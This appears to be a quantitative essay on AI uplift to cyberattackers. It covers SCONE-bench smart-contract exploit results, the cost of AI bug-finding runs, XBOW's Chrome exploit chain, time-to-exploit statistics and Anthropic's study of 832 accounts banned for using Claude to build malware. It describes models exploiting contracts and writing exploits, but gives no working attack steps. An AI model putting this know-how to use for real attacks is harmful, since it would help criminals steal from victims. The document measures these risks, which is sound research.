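We can measure value to an attacker directly for one kind of software, the smart contract. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money without human involvement, and a flaw in one can let a stranger withdraw the money. Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench, published by Anthropic, from 405 contracts that people exploited between 2020 and 2025. The benchmark runs entirely in simulation, recreating the blockchain as it stood at the time of each attack. An agent gets the contract's code, some tools and 60 minutes, and it succeeds if it ends up with at least 0.1 units more of the blockchain's currency than it started with. Its score is the amount it would have stolen.

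Ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts (51%), with up to eight attempts each, for a simulated $550 million. But the models' training data may have described many of these attacks, so Xiao and colleagues separately examined the contracts that attackers hit after that data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these contracts (56%), for up to $4.6 million.

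Two of the 19 flaws account for 92% of that money. The other 17 were worth about $370,000 in total, or roughly $22,000 each. Opus 4.5 took $3.7 million, $3.5 million of it from one contract. GPT-5 exploited the same contract but took only $1.12 million. Opus took more because it also attacked other places where the same flaw appeared. A simple success rate would not show this difference, which is a good reason to count dollars.

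The same concentration makes trends in dollars hard to trust. Over a year, the best results on the later contracts rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million, about 920-fold, while the share of contracts exploited rose from 2% to 56%, or 28-fold. Without the two largest flaws, the rise in dollars would have been about 74-fold. Xiao and colleagues estimate that simulated revenue doubled every 1.3 months, but they found little relationship between any of their measures of an exploit's complexity and its revenue. Revenue depended mainly on how much money the contract held. The total may therefore rise faster because an agent has exploited a richer contract, even if its skill has changed little.

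All of these contracts were known to be vulnerable, so none of this tells us whether an attacker would make a profit. In October 2025, Xiao and colleagues therefore ran agents on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, chosen partly because they had at least $1,000 available to trade. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 together. The scan with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. That gives

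cost per find = $3,476 ÷ 2 = $1,738

revenue per find = $3,694 ÷ 2 = $1,847

profit per find = $1,847 − $1,738 = $109

Most of the money was spent on contracts in which the agent found nothing. The result shows that fully automated theft could roughly break even in late 2025, before counting the work of building the agent. We can infer little more about profitability, because the result depends on two finds. If the scan had found only the larger flaw, worth about $2,500, it would have lost nearly $1,000. Two finds are statistically compatible with a long-run average of 0.24 to 7.2 per scan, or expected revenue of about $450 to $13,000 for the same spending.

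The larger flaw would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when the contract held more money. Four days after the agent found the smaller one, a real attacker independently exploited it and took about $1,000. At least one person could evidently find that flaw without this agent, so the agent's main benefit to an attacker of that ability may have been speed.

Because the margin is so thin, a modest fall in costs would raise the profit a lot. The median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70% across four generations of Claude models. If the cost of the whole scan fell by the same proportion and it found the same two flaws, the total profit would rise about twelvefold, from $218 to about $2,650.

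### The cost of the runs that fail

Xiao and colleagues divided the whole cost of their scan by the number of finds. Many reports of cheap hacking quote only the run that worked, which leaves the failures out of the calculation. On average,

cost per find = cost per run ÷ chance that a run succeeds

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw lets an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000 in total. Carlini and colleagues say the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed.

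Someone who wanted a flaw that serious would have had to budget for the full $20,000, because each run cost about $20 and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding one. The search also produced several dozen lesser findings. If there were 40 findings in all, and each was equally useful, the average cost was $500. The flaw therefore cost $50 if we ignore the failed runs, and as much as $20,000 if we count them and the buyer wanted only a flaw that serious. The higher figure is the relevant one for an attacker who needs a way into one particular system, since minor flaws may be worth nothing to them.

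The formula also shows that a better model can lower the cost per exploit even when it isn't cheaper to run, because more of its attempts succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. If both models had made the same number of attempts at the same cost per attempt, each working exploit would have cost about one-ninetieth as much with Mythos Preview.

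Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports an even lower price. Xint, which sells AI vulnerability discovery, tested seven publicly available models on a critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Eight months earlier, the best model had run for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding the flaw. One of the newer models found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

This is an informative comparison between models because the flaw was the same and Xint says it wasn't in their training data. The cost fell at least 80-fold, and possibly much more, since we don't know what finding the flaw with the older model would eventually have cost. But finding a new V8 flaw would cost more than $4.24, because Xint already knew there was something to find. An attacker would have to search many places that contain no flaw, or none the model can recognise. If one search in 200 succeeded,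 each find would cost about $850. Xint also tracked only one flaw, and the cost of finding another might have fallen much less.

Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) compares $25 of AI use with a broker's $500,000 offer for a way to run code on WordPress sites. The $25 is the cost of a successful search, while the $500,000 is the highest price anyone might pay. The comparison also assumes that the exploit would stay exclusive, but two other companies reproduced it within days of the announcement.

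Some benchmarks report the cost of failed attempts. SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)* lists costs for V8 tasks whether or not the agent solved them. Eight of the failures cost between $6 and $29 each, $112 in total. Each amount is trivial, and an attacker who paid only for successes would not notice it, but a serious search may consist mostly of such failures.

### XBOW's Chrome chain

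Like failed runs, people's time is often left out of cost estimates. The clearest example is XBOW's Chrome exploit chain, which took six days, from 2 to 7 August 2026. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) says that Google paid $250,000 for it, the first award of that size under rules introduced in April. XBOW later used its logs to estimate the AI charges at about $40,000. That figure leaves out staff time, but it covers the entire campaign, including searches that led nowhere, so it is a much better cost estimate than one based on a single successful run.

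Dolan-Gavitt, the researcher who built the awarded chain with the agents, estimates that before language models a team of four would have needed six to nine months. That is 24 to 36 person-months. Six days of one person's time is about 0.2 of a month, so the naive saving in labour is

24 ÷ 0.2 = 120 to 36 ÷ 0.2 = 180

The estimate that an expert became 120 to 180 times as productive leaves out the preparation for the August sprint. The Hacker News reports that XBOW set itself the challenge at a staff meeting in January, and that its first full Chrome chain took two months. The sprint drew on what people had learned since then. We know the dates of this preparation but not the hours, so the table includes several possible totals.

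| Work charged to the awarded chain | Person-months | Labour saving |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher for six days | 0.2 | 120–180 times |
| The same, plus one person for two months on the first chain | 2.2 | 11–16 times |
| One person full-time from January to August | 7 | 3.4–5.1 times |
| Four people full-time from January to August | 28 | 0.9–1.3 times |

The saving drops from more than a hundredfold to roughly fourfold if one person worked on Chrome the whole time, and it disappears if four did. The last row probably understates the saving. The preparation also produced the first chain, so half of it should arguably be counted toward that chain. Dolan-Gavitt's hypothetical team of four would presumably have brought its own years of experience, which the six to nine months don't include. XBOW can also reuse what it learned. If one researcher spent seven months on the first awarded chain,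 preparation included, and then built nine more in six days each, the average would be 0.88 person-months per chain, a saving of about 27 to 41 times. The original hundredfold figure is closer to the saving on the next chain than to the saving on this one.

All of these ratios depend on an estimate, by someone whose company sells AI hacking tools, of how long the job used to take. A comparable project suggests that the first such chain still takes months. In *Journey to Root, Episode I*, the security company Calif describes a Chrome chain of five flaws that it built with Gemini, Claude and Codex over three months of part-time work. Google paid $117,000 for it. XBOW's first chain took a similar time, two months, and its six days are the exception.

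We can use the award to compare pay without guessing anyone's salary. Spread over 24 to 36 person-months, $250,000 comes to about $6,900 to $10,400 a month, which few experts able to break Chrome would accept. If XBOW's chain took seven person-months, the award minus the $40,000 comes to $30,000 a month, though any AI charges before August would reduce that. Even on cautious assumptions, agents may have made an unprofitable bounty profitable, so we should expect more experts to try for it.

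Bounty records may not show how many attempts succeed. Google's rules allow at most four awards of $250,000 a year, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Pesquisadores usam IA para encontrar falhas no Google Chrome* (2026). If agents enabled researchers to build 40 qualifying exploit chains, the number of top awards would still be four. The bounty also excludes some flaws that an attacker could use. While preparing its submission, XBOW had to replace one flaw with a backup because Google already knew about it. A criminal could have kept using that flaw until users installed a patch.

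### What the chain says about experts and novices

XBOW's agents searched the code, tested ideas and wrote the first drafts of the exploit. According to Dolan-Gavitt, the researchers divided the problem into parts, chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the agents' results, redirected searches and decided which pieces to combine. Someone who doesn't know the parts of a browser exploit could hardly do this, so the speed-up, perhaps severalfold, is for experts.

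Even easier targets take a good deal of expert time. Hacktron's *i let claude opus to write me a chrome exploit* describes an exploit chain for an outdated version of Chrome. Building it took $2,283 in AI charges and about 20 hours of expert guidance. At $100 an hour, the expert's time would have cost almost as much as the model. A novice could pay the AI charges but would have to hire someone to provide the guidance. The weakest attacker on RAND's scale has $1,000 to spend, which would not cover the AI charges for this chain, and XBOW's AI charges were 40 times that budget.

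The best counterexample comes from Carlini and colleagues, who report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find ways of running code remotely, left it overnight, and had a complete working exploit in the morning. If that happened routinely, the researcher's guidance would matter much less than XBOW's account suggests. But these engineers are technical users, and they have colleagues who build tools for this purpose. We also don't know how many engineers tried this and got no exploit, which is the denominator problem again. A trial that gave novices the same model, a fixed budget and a fixed set of targets, and recorded every run, would show how much the guidance matters.

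## Time from disclosure to exploitation

An attacker can skip the search for a new flaw by waiting for somebody else to publish one. The exploit lifetimes that matter to brokers end at roughly that point. In BountyBench, agents did much better at exploiting flaws that the researchers had described to them than at finding flaws, so we would expect them to help attackers exploit published flaws, which should make attacks start sooner after disclosure. But security firms' recent averages for the time from disclosure to first attack differ widely, at minus 7 days (before disclosure), 5 days and 80 days.

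### Three clocks

To calculate an average time-to-exploit, analysts have to choose which event counts as disclosure, which counts as exploitation, which flaws to include, and whether to report a mean or a median.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures time to exploitation from the day the patch is released. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean for 2025 was −7 days, so attackers began exploiting vulnerabilities, on average, a week before a patch was available.

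Rapid7 found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 days in 2025. Each year's median covers only flaws that were published that year and score 7 to 10 on CVSS, the standard ten-point severity scale.

*State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by VulnCheck, a firm that tracks exploited flaws, measures the time from the appearance of a flaw's CVE record (its entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) to the earliest evidence of exploitation. It includes every flaw for which such evidence first emerged during the period, even if the flaw had been public for years. The median time fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

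All three figures could describe the same attacks, as these eight hypothetical flaws show. Attackers first exploited all eight in the same year, and each patch was released on the day the flaw was published.

| Flaw | Published | Days from publication to exploitation | Days from publication to CISA listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | This year | −60 | 1 |
| B | This year | −3 | 3 |
| C | This year | 5 | 7 |
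| D | This year | 30 | 35 |
| E | Last year | 130 | 140 |
| F, G, H | Earlier | 400, 700 and 1,500 | Never |

The mean time to exploitation for this year's flaws, A to D, is −7 days. Their median time to CISA's list is 5 days. The median time to exploitation for all eight flaws is 80 days, halfway between D and E. So the published figures don't contradict each other, but we can't compare one firm's figure for one year with another firm's for the next.

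### Why the mean fell below zero

Mandiant has the longest series. The first two figures below come from SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*, the next two from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and the figure for 2024 from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

| Period | Mean time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
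| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

The mean combines the negative intervals of zero-days with the positive ones of n-days. It can therefore fall because the proportion of zero-days has risen. matthewnichols (2024), in *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a post on Google's security forum, counts 97 zero-days and 41 n-days among the 138 exploited flaws in Mandiant's 2023 data. That is 70% zero-days, up from about 62% in the previous two years. Suppose attackers always exploit n-days 30 days after the patch and zero-days 15 days before it. The change in proportions alone then takes the mean from positive to negative:

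62% zero-days: 0.38 × 30 − 0.62 × 15 = 2.1 days

70% zero-days: 0.30 × 30 − 0.70 × 15 = −1.5 days

A single extreme case can also lower the mean by six days, the whole fall between 2024 and 2025. In a set of 100 flaws, one zero-day that attackers had been using for 600 days before the patch would do this, though it would mainly reflect how long defenders took to notice. Mandiant removes outliers, but this also changes the mean a great deal. According to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, the 5-day mean for 2023 leaves out 15 flaws with unusually long intervals, and would be 47 days with them.

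The dates of first exploitation are uncertain. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that the date often never becomes public, or is known only to the month or quarter. Investigators can also revise it to an earlier date. One group sent extortion emails to users of Oracle's business software in September 2025, and Mandiant then found evidence that the break-ins had begun by August. As investigators get better at reconstructing old attacks, the first known exploitation moves earlier.

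### The wait for CISA's list

Rapid7's interval ends when CISA lists a flaw, so it includes the time CISA takes to learn of an attack, confirm it and update the catalogue. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), the company's own evidence often predated CISA's by days, months or even years, so this delay can be long. If CISA worked faster, Rapid7's median would fall even if attackers didn't change.

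Flaws from 2025 have also had less time to reach CISA's list than flaws from 2024. Unless Rapid7 gave both years the same length of follow-up, this could explain much of the fall in its mean from 61.0 days to 28.5. For example, if 90 of every 100 flaws that CISA eventually lists take an average of 20 days and the other ten take an average of 430, the mean is 20 days until the last ten start to appear and 61 days once all are listed. The median is less sensitive to late cases, so its fall from 8.5 to 5.0 days is better evidence of a real change, though only in the time to listing.

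Rapid7 also counted flaws that had no known exploitation but scored at least 0.7 out of 1 on EPSS, a system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. The count fell from 338 in 2024 to 65 in 2025. Rapid7 concludes that attackers now use promising flaws almost immediately. But average scores fell sharply across all critical flaws that year, so fewer would have reached 0.7 even if attackers had not become faster.

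In Rapid7's data for the third quarter of 2026, attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average (Townsend, 2026), and 71% of vulnerability exploitation started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). These figures are comparable with the 5-day series only if Rapid7 kept the same endpoint and the same set of flaws.

### How more disclosures can lower the median

VulnCheck's median has a different weakness, because it mixes new flaws with old ones. When the number of new flaws rises, a larger share of the exploited flaws will be new, even if individual flaws are no more dangerous than before.

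Suppose that of every 10,000 flaws published in a half-year, attackers exploit 50 within a month of publication and another 30 in the following five months. They also exploit 100 flaws from earlier years, all more than six months old. Then the number of flaws published each half-year doubles.

| | 10,000 new flaws | 20,000 new flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited within a month | 50 | 100 |
| Exploited after one to six months | 30 | 60 |
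| Older flaws exploited | 100 | 100 |
| Total exploited | 180 | 260 |
| Share exploited within a month | 28% | 38% |
| Median age at exploitation | Over six months | About 3.5 months |

The median time from disclosure to exploitation has fallen by at least 40%, although each flaw's risk is the same and attackers are no faster. The drop is temporary, because the extra flaws will age and attackers will exploit some of them long after disclosure.

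This could explain the fall in VulnCheck's figure from 120 days to 80. Disclosures rose by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's counts by age allow a rough test.

| Age at first evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
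| 1–2 years | 92 (10.4%) | 56 (11.3%) |
| Over 2 years | 228 (25.8%) | 92 (18.6%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

(The top row includes two flaws in each period that had no published record.)

The share of flaws exploited within a month rises by ten points in the invented example, but in VulnCheck's data it rose only from 38.0% to 38.6%. About 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 reached VulnCheck's list within 31 days, similar to earlier half-year groups (196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025). The simple version of the explanation fails because disclosures rose 45%, so we would expect closer to 280 if the risk per flaw had not changed.

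The drop in the share of flaws more than two years old, from 25.8% in 2025 to 18.6% in 2026, fits the fall in the median much better. If we remove enough of those old flaws from the 2025 data to match the 2026 share, the median drops to between 75 and 90 days. We interpolated this range because VulnCheck publishes age bands, not individual ages. The drop is about as large as the one VulnCheck reported, even though no flaw in this calculation is exploited sooner.

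Old flaws may have become rarer in the data because VulnCheck changed how it collects evidence. During 2025 it added the security company CrowdSec as a source and launched its own "canaries", real vulnerable machines that it watches for attacks. New sensors can reveal a backlog of old flaws that attackers had been using unnoticed, which would raise the median for that year and let it fall again afterwards. I don't know how large this effect was, but VulnCheck could measure it by recalculating both medians with only the sources it had throughout.

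Chance may also have played a part. If we treat the 495 flaws as a random sample, the 2026 median could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 110 days, and the 2025 median is uncertain too. The mix of software also changed, with content management systems, which run websites, rising from 18% of exploited flaws in 2025 to 33% in the first half of 2026. A comparison within each type of software would be more convincing than the overall median.

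### Fewer attacks before publication, more soon after

The table shows two opposite changes within the first month, although VulnCheck emphasises that early exploitation has held steady. By VulnCheck's figures, the share of flaws exploited on or before publication day fell from 28.93% to 23.43%, close to the 23.6% it recorded for 2024. The number of flaws exploited 1 to 31 days after publication nearly doubled, from 6.7 a month to 12.5.

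The second change is what we would expect if agents helped attackers turn published flaws into exploits. But disclosures also rose by about half, so most of the increase could come from attackers having more new flaws to exploit. Some could also come from makers publishing their records sooner. Publishing the records of 27 flaws a few days earlier would move those flaws from the first row of the table to the second, which is enough to account for the fall in the first row.

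Exploitation before publication also differs slightly from zero-day exploitation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity explains that some makers issued a public advisory first, attackers then exploited the flaw, and the CVE record came last. VulnCheck itself published the records for 81 of the exploited flaws in 2025 and 34 in the first half of 2026, in some cases presumably because attackers were already using the flaws. If all of those flaws belong in the first row, leaving them out reduces the fall in that row's share from 5.5 percentage points to about 4.

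### Whether attackers exploit more flaws

*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) gives a more worrying picture than VulnCheck. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6, too large an increase to attribute to chance. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. Exploited flaws that Google rates as high-risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026.

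From the rounded averages, we can estimate how many of Google's exploited flaws were n-days:

2025: 127 − (12 × 8) = 31, or 2.6 a month

January to August 2026: 141 − (8 × 11) = 53, or 6.6 a month

So n-days account for somewhat more than half of the increase. Their rate more than doubled, which is consistent with the near-doubling in VulnCheck's 1–31 day band. But the two sources are not fully independent, because VulnCheck collects public reports of exploitation, probably including some of Google's.

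Disclosures grew too, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Other counts of exploited flaws also grew more slowly than disclosures. According to figures from Talos, Cisco's threat research unit, published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws rose 37% (reported in Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). VulnCheck's count of newly exploited flaws rose only 10% from one half-year to the next.

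Google's count may be rising so much faster than VulnCheck's because the two cover very different sets of flaws. VulnCheck counted 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, CISA added 245 to its catalogue, and Google counted 127. VulnCheck's total includes many flaws in plugins for WordPress websites and in other products that rarely appear on the shorter lists. Attackers may have increased their use of serious flaws in widely used products while everything else stayed about the same. That would show up clearly in Google's data but hardly at all in VulnCheck's.

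A list can also grow because its coverage improves. Rapid7 found that the number of serious flaws exploited in their year of publication rose from 7 in 2022 to 146 in 2025. But Mandiant was tracking 246 exploited flaws disclosed in 2021 and 2022, so Rapid7's 2022 count was probably very incomplete, and part of the twentyfold rise must come from better coverage. Better coverage is less likely to explain Google's recent rise. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its counts can change as past incidents come to light, but the 2025 total has had longer to grow this way than the 2026 total.

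The total number of disclosures is a poor measure of attacks. Microsoft's monthly release averaged about 100 flaws before June 2026, according to Talos. October's release contained 1,415, and attackers had exploited one of them. If defenders using AI find most of the newly disclosed flaws, the share of flaws that attackers exploit will fall no matter how much attackers also gain from AI.

### Flaws that AI found

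Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck could trace to AI-assisted discovery. The overall ratio of exploited to published flaws was 1.4%, so VulnCheck concludes that attackers are no more likely to exploit flaws found with AI.

The two rates are not directly comparable, because the 1.4% includes attacks on old flaws. It is the number of flaws newly exploited in the half-year divided by the number newly published, and 148 of the 495 exploited flaws were more than a year old. About 200 flaws were exploited within a month, which is 0.6% of the roughly 35,000 new flaws in the period. Even if all 347 exploited flaws less than a year old had been published in that half-year, the rate would be only 1.0%. Flaws found by AI, most of which are presumably recent, may therefore be attacked somewhat more often than other new flaws. But 14 cases are statistically compatible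 with any rate from 0.7% to 2.2%, so there may be no difference.

Google found that half of the flaws probably discovered by AI allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of other flaws. It rated 39% of the AI-found flaws low-risk, compared with 69% of the rest. We might expect AI-found flaws to be more serious, because developers point their agents at important software. Google warns that public data undercount AI discoveries, since CVE records have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix flaws without requesting a record.

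These figures do not yet include many of the flaws found by AI. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from its bug-finding programme, Project Glasswing. VulnCheck could match 126 of them to published CVE records, and attackers had exploited one of those. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) adds that Glasswing began only in April, and similar programmes at Microsoft and OpenAI in May, so none of them ran for the full half-year.

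The best-documented attack on an AI-found flaw involved remote-access software from BeyondTrust. An AI research agent from the company Hacktron found the flaw, which let an outsider run commands without logging in. Greig (2026, *Google*) reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of public disclosure, and five more groups within seven. The groups stole data and installed malware, including cryptocurrency miners.

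Judging by Rapid7's figures, four days is short but about normal for serious flaws that attackers do exploit. The case also doesn't show that the attackers used AI. An agent found the flaw for defenders, and the attackers may have read the disclosure and written the exploit by hand. The exploitation rate of AI-found flaws is a limited measure of uplift for the same reason, since it depends on who discovered the flaw rather than on what helped the attacker. If criminals' agents found a zero-day, it would probably be recorded as an ordinary zero-day with no mention of AI.

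### Whether AI is shortening the interval

Most of the decline in Mandiant's series happened before there were capable coding agents. The mean fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 5 in 2023, or about 13 days a year. From 2023 to 2025, as agents became useful, it fell another 12 days to −7, or 6 days a year. These rates are very rough because the method and the proportion of zero-days changed, but they show no sign that agents accelerated the decline before 2026.

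The firms are cautious about AI's role. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may find it easier to use AI on patches and published exploit code than to look for new zero-days. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* provides some direct evidence, describing one zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Townsend reports that AI appeared in 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026. That is probably an underestimate, because an exploit written by an agent can look the same as one written by a person.

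Automation could shorten the interval without AI. Once someone has a working exploit for a common product, ordinary scanning software can try it on every exposed machine within hours. Rapid7 also credits specialisation among criminals, who can sell each other access and pool their expertise.

Published exploit code is another possible cause, though AI now produces some of that as well. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's researchers reviewed over 20,000 public exploits and analyses in 2025, and 17,800 by mid-August 2026. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 40% higher than the 2025 total. Much of the material is useless. The researchers rejected repositories most often because they contained no exploit code, and fakes written by AI are now common for well-known flaws.

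AI can shorten the time from disclosure to exploitation even when attackers don't use it, for example when a criminal copies a working exploit that a researcher wrote with an agent and published. A study that adjusted for published exploit code would remove this indirect effect, but one that didn't could attribute to AI the effect of exploits that people wrote without it.

In 2023, the release of exploit code had no consistent relationship with when attacks began. Mandiant compared two flaws with nearly the maximum severity score. The first, in a WordPress payment plugin, was simple to exploit, and attackers were using it the day after exploit code appeared. The second was in Fortinet's remote-access software, where an exploit had to get past several protections, and attacks began almost three months after the code came out. Agents could hardly have shortened the first interval, but they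 could have taken weeks off the second. Any effect of AI should therefore be easiest to see in flaws that are public, valuable and hard to exploit.

Better detection can shorten or lengthen the measured time from disclosure to exploitation. The recorded interval shrinks when defenders notice an attack on a new flaw sooner, but if they start watching old products that nobody had monitored, they find attacks that came long after disclosure, which raises VulnCheck's median.

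Agents could even lengthen the average time from disclosure to exploitation. Time-to-exploit statistics leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody exploits. If agents made it worthwhile to attack thousands of neglected flaws from 2022, the average age at exploitation would rise even though attackers were exploiting more flaws.

### A study that could isolate AI

A better study would begin with all newly disclosed flaws and record whether attackers exploited each one within 30 days. It would then compare similar flaws disclosed before and after the release of a capable model. To separate AI's effect from other changes over the same period, it would also need a second group of flaws whose exploitation the model should not affect much.

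Researchers could form the groups by testing an older model and the new one on each flaw in a closed laboratory. The first group would contain flaws that only the new model can exploit. The second would contain flaws of similar severity, in similar products, that both models can exploit or neither can. The estimate is then

effect = (change in the first group's exploitation rate) − (change in the second group's)

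Suppose attackers exploited 0.8% of each group before the release, and 2.0% of the first group and 1.2% of the second after it. The estimated effect of the new model is (2.0 − 0.8) − (1.2 − 0.8) = 0.8 percentage points. The second group's rise of 0.4 points comes from automation, better detection and other factors that affected both groups. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new model.

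The study would have to be large because exploitation is rare. Rapid7 found that attackers exploited 0.8% of high and critical flaws in 2025, so the starting rate in the example is realistic. For an 80% chance of detecting the 0.8-point effect, each group would need about 5,800 flaws before the release and the same number after it. About 18,100 such flaws appeared in 2025. If they were split evenly between the two groups, researchers would need almost eight months of data on either side of the release, and developers would probably release several other models in that time.

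The study could be much smaller if it covered only products that attackers often target. Fewer than 900 flaws per group would be enough in each period, given a starting rate of 5% and proportionally larger changes. Using the same canary machines throughout would keep detection constant and give accurate dates. The study would also need to record how quickly users patched, since defenders have the new model too and might patch the flaws before attackers exploit them.

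Even this design would provide little evidence about novices if it recorded only the first attack on each flaw, because the first attacker is usually among the most skilled. Less skilled attackers tend to come later, so any help they get from coding agents should affect the time until the fifth or tenth group exploits a flaw more than the time until the first does. In the BeyondTrust case, the number of groups rose from one by day four to six by day seven. If researchers counted groups the same way for hundreds of flaws, they could see whether the gap between the first attackers and later ones is shrinking.

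## Recorded use of AI by attackers

The date a vulnerability was exploited seldom shows whether the attacker used AI. AI developers can often tell because they can read the requests of users they ban, and investigators sometimes recover attackers' session logs. Researchers also study what criminals write about AI on underground forums. Unlike most trials and competitions, these records cover people who actually write malware. They leave little doubt that attackers, from beginners to state teams, use AI, but they provide much less evidence of how much it helps.

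### Anthropic's banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found these accounts. The sample isn't random even among banned accounts, because it includes only those with enough detail to match their activity to ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques.

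Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude for malware development, a category in ATT&CK. Guru and colleagues' examples of this broad category include custom scripts and automated account management, so fewer than two-thirds of the accounts may have written malware in the usual sense. About 65% used Claude to disguise code or files. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between machines in a victim's network.

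Safeguards probably detect requests for malware more easily than routine programming used for crime. Building a web page to sell stolen data, for example, looks much like any other web development. The share of malware writers among everyone who uses Claude for crime could therefore be much lower than 67.3%.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100:

risk score = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30)

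An account's score is the sum of its points for threat, vulnerability and impact. Threat covers the person's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Vulnerability covers how much the model and the product the person used it through could help with the requested harm. Impact covers actual or potential consequences. An account with 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact scores 60, well above the average of 46.8. Multiplying the parts would give it zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that investigators would notice working malware before anyone used it. They note that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

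### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. That rise is too large to put down to chance, but counting accounts above a cut-off may make the change look larger than it was. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, adding about six points to every account's score would produce the same rise in the share.

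Better detection could also explain the rise, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, and we can calculate how much better it would have to be:

recorded odds = true odds × (chance of catching a riskier account ÷ chance of catching a low-risk one)

The odds that a recorded account was medium-risk or higher rose about 2.5-fold, from 0.50 (0.335 ÷ 0.665) in the first half to 1.28 (0.561 ÷ 0.439) in the second. If attackers hadn't changed, Anthropic would have had to get much better at catching the riskier accounts in particular, for example by going from catching 10% of both kinds to catching 25% of the riskier ones and 10% of the others. That would be a large improvement for six months, though not impossible.

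Guru and colleagues also found a small shift in what people used Claude for. The category that includes malware development became 12% less frequent, while looking up user accounts on a system, which usually happens after a break-in, became 8.9% more frequent. They take this as a sign that more attackers were using Claude during live operations. But the same shift would appear in Anthropic's records if the company had got better at spotting live operations.

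### When breadth no longer reveals skill

In Anthropic's study, the number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score (0.27, or about 7% of the variation). Technical skill was also weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28, or about 8%). The highest-scoring attacker, a suspected Chinese state group, used 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. Investigators have often treated an attacker who uses many techniques as a skilled one. The median account used 16, which Guru and colleagues think might have indicated a mature, well-funded operation five years ago.

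Agents are an obvious explanation for the weak correlations, since a novice can ask for a complete attack and let the agent choose the techniques. The way Anthropic built the dataset may also have weakened the correlations. Anthropic left out accounts with little detail, which probably removed many that used only a few techniques, raising the median number of techniques and narrowing the range. Claude graded each person's skill from their prompts and tool use, and those grades are bound to contain errors.

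If the number of techniques an attacker uses no longer indicates skill, estimates that use it to sort attackers into tiers will be inaccurate. Suppose there are 800 novices and 200 professionals, and an analyst classifies anyone who uses at least 15 techniques as a professional.

| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Novices using at least 15 techniques | 40 (5%) | 400 (50%) |
| Professionals using at least 15 techniques | 180 (90%) | 180 (90%) |
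| Attackers classified as professionals | 220 | 580 |
| Share of those who really are professionals | 82% | 31% |

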